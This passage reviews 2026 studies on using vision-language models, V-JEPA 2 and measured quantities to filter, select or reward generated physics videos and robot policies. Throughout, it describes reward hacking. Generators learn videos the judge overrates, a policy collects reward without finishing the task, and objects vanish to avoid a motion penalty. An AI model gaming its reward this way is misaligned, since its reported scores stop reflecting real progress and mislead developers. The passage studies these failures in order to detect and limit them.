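Current filters may miss brief physics violations. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot model trained partly on generated videos. Gemini screens these videos, using 16 frames to check whether they follow the instruction and eight to check whether the movement is plausible. In a five-second clip, eight evenly spaced frames are about 0.7 seconds apart, so they would usually miss two objects passing through each other for 0.2 seconds. *RoboGaze* (2026) uses several specialised VLM checks and has another VLM verify their findings.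 Of the generated demonstrations it selected, 80% were good, versus 71% for the comparison method.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested in *RoboCurate* whether filtering generated videos improves a robot policy trained on them. They generated 10,000 robot videos and used a program to infer the robot's actions in each. They trained the policy first on the videos and inferred actions, along with real demonstrations, and then on 300 simulated demonstrations of each test task. The table gives the policy's success rate on the 24 simulated test tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

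| Filter | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| A VLM asked whether the video violates basic physics | 22.8% |
| VideoCon-Physics, a VLM that predicts whether a video follows physical laws | 23.0% |
| RoboCurate's VLM check of the robot's movement | 24.2% |
| The same, plus a replay of the actions in a simulator | 29.3% |

With 1,200 attempts per row, the small gains from the VLM filters could be luck. The replay check produced a larger gain. It runs the inferred actions in a simulator, and a small classifier checks whether the simulated robot moves like the one in the video. Of 400 videos that the researchers checked by hand, 27 looked right but had the wrong actions attached. The replay check caught 19 of these, and the basic-physics VLM filter caught one. The VLM never received the actions, so even a perfect judge of physics would have missed these errors.

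The replay has the opposite weakness, because it compares the robot's movement and so could pass a clip in which the arm moves correctly but the cup slides too early. The full filter also helped less when the policy had more simulated demonstrations of the test tasks. With 1,000 demonstrations per task instead of 300, it raised the success rate from 34.0% to 34.6%.

*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) reports that real robots improved after training on world-model rollouts selected by a trained judge. But comparing the robots before and after this training can't separate the effect of the judge's selection from the effect of the extra data.

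### Training a model to please the judge

A filter can only choose among videos the generator already makes, but training can move the generator towards new kinds of video, including kinds the judge was never tested on. Developers already train this way. For example, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a video model trained on six scores, one of them for physical plausibility.

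In a common method called GRPO, the generator makes several videos for the same prompt and the judge gives each one a reward R. Training then makes each video more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If the judge gives two of eight videos a 1 and the rest a 0, the advantage is 1.73 for those two and -0.58 for the others. If one of the two passed only because the judge missed a violation, training reinforces that video as much as the physically correct one. If videos with such violations are easier to produce than correct ones, they can come to make up most of the generator's output.

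In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Wan 2.2 to generate videos of an object finding its way through a maze. Before this training, the object followed the best path exactly in 33.3% of regular mazes. Training with Qwen2.5-VL 7B as the judge lowered this to 11.1%, while training with a reward computed from the object's tracked path raised it to 61.1%.

The VLM gave high scores to objects that moved smoothly and purposefully along the wrong path. It also gave a perfect score to a visibly glitchy video and wrote that it had no glitches. Random errors would mostly have slowed training, but the generator ended up much worse than it started, which suggests that training steered it towards videos the VLM overrated.

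In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with robot policies. Qwen3-VL 8B judged whether a robot's simulated attempts at a task called Assemble-Nut had succeeded. The policy earned more reward as training went on but never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

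False successes are so harmful because a new policy fails most of the time. In a can-moving task, the VLM counted 26.1% of unfinished attempts as successes. If a policy succeeded in 10 of its first 1,000 attempts, a judge with that error rate would reward the 10 successes and about 258 failures, so 96% of the rewards would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the VLM. A second VLM rewrote the judge's instructions and tested them on clips from a few demonstrations, with false successes weighted 100 times as heavily as missed ones. For the can task, false successes fell to zero, while the share of real successes that the judge recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. The policy in the example would now get only about seven rewards, but all of them would be deserved. (The zero comes from the same clips that guided the rewriting, so the rate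 on new attempts is probably higher.)

Policies trained with the new instructions did better in simulation. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, they did about as well as policies trained with a hand-written test of success. A judge that supplies rewards can therefore still be useful if it misses some successes, as long as it almost never rewards a failure.

A policy trained inside a world model can exploit the world model's errors as well as the judge's. If a generated cup jumps into the gripper whenever the gripper closes a centimetre short of it, and the judge accepts this, the policy will learn to stop short.

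### Where VLM rewards helped

Narayanan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a VLM reward more successfully in *PhyCo*. Their generator lets a user set physical properties such as friction, bounciness and the force on an object. They first trained it on simulated videos, then used a VLM to make it follow the settings more closely. Because they chose the settings, they knew the right answers to yes/no questions such as whether the friction was within a certain range. The generator's loss, which training tries to reduce, is

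$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\left(\zeta_+^{(i)} - \zeta_-^{(i)}\right)$$

Here ζ₊ and ζ₋ are the VLM's logits for the right and wrong answers to question i, and σ turns their difference into a probability. If ζ₊ is 1 higher than ζ₋, the question adds 0.31 to the loss, and if it is 3 higher, the question adds 0.05. Because this reward is differentiable, the researchers can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss and adjust the generator accordingly. With a plain score, they would only know which videos did better.

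The best evidence that this worked comes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with real recordings of the same events. The VLM reward raised the score from 38.9 to 43.6 for clips of the length used in training, but only from 35.3 to 36.3 for longer ones. A separate measure of motion realism barely changed. The generator also followed its settings more closely, with the average error in force direction falling from 38 to 23 degrees. But a fine-tuned VLM of the same type as the judge measured that error, so part of the gain could come from reward hacking.

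Several features of PhyCo probably limited the hacking. The judge answered narrow questions with known answers, and after fine-tuning on simulated videos it got 84.8% of them right. Training with the reward lasted only 100 steps and changed only the layers that process the physical settings. A longer run might be riskier, because the same gradients can produce changes that fool the judge without improving the motion.

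Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used different protections in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*. They trained language models to write programs that draw physical events, such as a charged particle spiralling up the inside of a dome. VLMs answered between 4 and 12 questions about each animation, such as whether the particle slowed down. The reward was 1 if every answer was yes and 0 otherwise, including when the program crashed.

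Three VLMs voted on each animation during training, and a fourth, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, was the judge in testing. If each training judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad animations, a majority vote accepts only 2.8% of them when the judges' errors are independent, but still 10% when all three make the same errors. The test judge is not fully independent of the training judges either, because one of them, Qwen3-VL, is its successor.

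Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate for a 7-billion-parameter model's animations from 4.4% to 11.1%. The test judge agreed with people on 88.2% of animations before this training and 88.7% after, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 87%. Wang and colleagues take this agreement as evidence against reward hacking.

The judge's agreement with people is weaker evidence than it looks because so few animations passed. The judge and people disagreed on 11.3% of animations, slightly more than the 11.1% that passed. If both percentages cover the same animations, the agreement figure alone can't rule out that nearly every pass was a mistake. A better check is the share of passed animations that people also accept, which a developer could measure at intervals during training. If that share falls while the reward rises, the generator is probably exploiting the judge.

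The study does show that letting the judge watch the animation helps. When a language model judged only the code, it gave scores that were at least as high during training, but the final animations were worse.

### Choosing videos with V-JEPA

A judge can also improve a generator's output without training, by picking the best of several videos. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 16 videos at a time and kept the one with the lowest V-JEPA 2 surprise, the mismatch between the model's prediction and what follows. For comparison, they also selected videos using two small VLMs, based on the logit of a positive answer to a question about plausibility. The table gives Physics-IQ scores.

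| Generator | No selection | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM | 27.8 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| MAGI-1, starting from an image | 29.8 | 25.0 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 38.3 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Sora 2 | 42.3 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| MAGI-1, starting from a video | 55.2 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 60.3 |

V-JEPA 2 raised every generator's score by four to seven points, while the VLMs helped little and sometimes lowered it. The task suits V-JEPA 2 because the 16 videos start from the same scene, so much of the variation in surprise between scenes cancels out. It suits the VLMs less well because they were asked one direct question about plausibility, a format in which VLMs did little better than guessing in Milkey and colleagues' test. A stronger VLM asked about particular errors might have done much better.

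People noticed a smaller improvement. Yuan and colleagues showed them pairs of videos, one of them from a version of the method that also steers the generator towards low surprise. Ignoring ties, people preferred that video's physics in 53% to 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. (The paper also gives figures of up to 69.6% that count a tie as half a win. Counting ties this way should move a result towards 50%, so these figures must come from a different way of combining the votes.)

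Selecting for low surprise can also make videos follow their prompts less well, because V-JEPA 2 never receives the prompt. When MAGI-1 generated videos from text alone, the share with good physics rose from 25.0% to 32.8%, according to an automatic evaluator, but the share that followed the prompt fell from 54.4% to 45.3%. One possible reason is that a video in which little happens is easy to predict. That can't explain the gains on Physics-IQ, which compares the movement with a real recording. Yuan and colleagues also report that V-JEPA 2 has a limited understanding of weight and friction.

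### Rewards computed by measurement

*Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists measured quantities as another source of physics rewards. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used them in *What about gravity in video generation?* to train a generator on falls, throws and slides. Their software estimates the optical flow φ, which is how far each part of the image moves from one frame to the next. If the forces on an object are constant, its speed should change by the same amount each frame, so this penalty should be zero:

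$$r_t = \lVert \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

An object that moves 2, 5 and then 8 pixels gets a penalty of 0. One that moves 2, 5 and then 6 gets (6 - 10 + 2)², or 4.

The penalty is also 0 when an object vanishes, because nothing moves. When Le and colleagues trained with this penalty alone, some objects vanished. They stopped this by adding a second penalty, which compares the video's V-JEPA 2 vectors with those of a correct simulation. Together, the two penalties improved five measures of accuracy by an average of 9.75%.

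Without the second penalty, the generator made objects disappear, but the average scores barely reflected this. The average improvement was still 8.1%, and the error in acceleration was lower than with both penalties. Someone who looked only at the scores might have chosen this version.

The path-tracking reward in Wan-R1 has a similar weakness. A generator could solve a maze by removing its walls, so Liu and colleagues gave 20% of the reward for leaving the maze unchanged. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training raised the share of exact solutions from 4.2% to 30.6%, but the score for keeping the maze intact fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. With their weights, that fall lowers the reward by about 0.04 points, while the extra exact solutions raise it by about 0.08, so damaging the maze would increase the total reward if it helped to solve the puzzle. Liu and colleagues do not determine why the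 score fell.

A measured reward also covers only what its formula describes. The constant-acceleration penalty would not penalize a fall at half of normal gravity, but it would penalize a correct bounce, because the ball's velocity changes suddenly when it hits the floor.

Combining measurement with a VLM could make the judge harder for a generator to hack. Optical flow can detect an uneven fall that a VLM would miss, and the VLM may detect that a ball has vanished. A developer should first test the VLM on clips in which objects vanish, since Yang and colleagues' persistence question did not cover this case.
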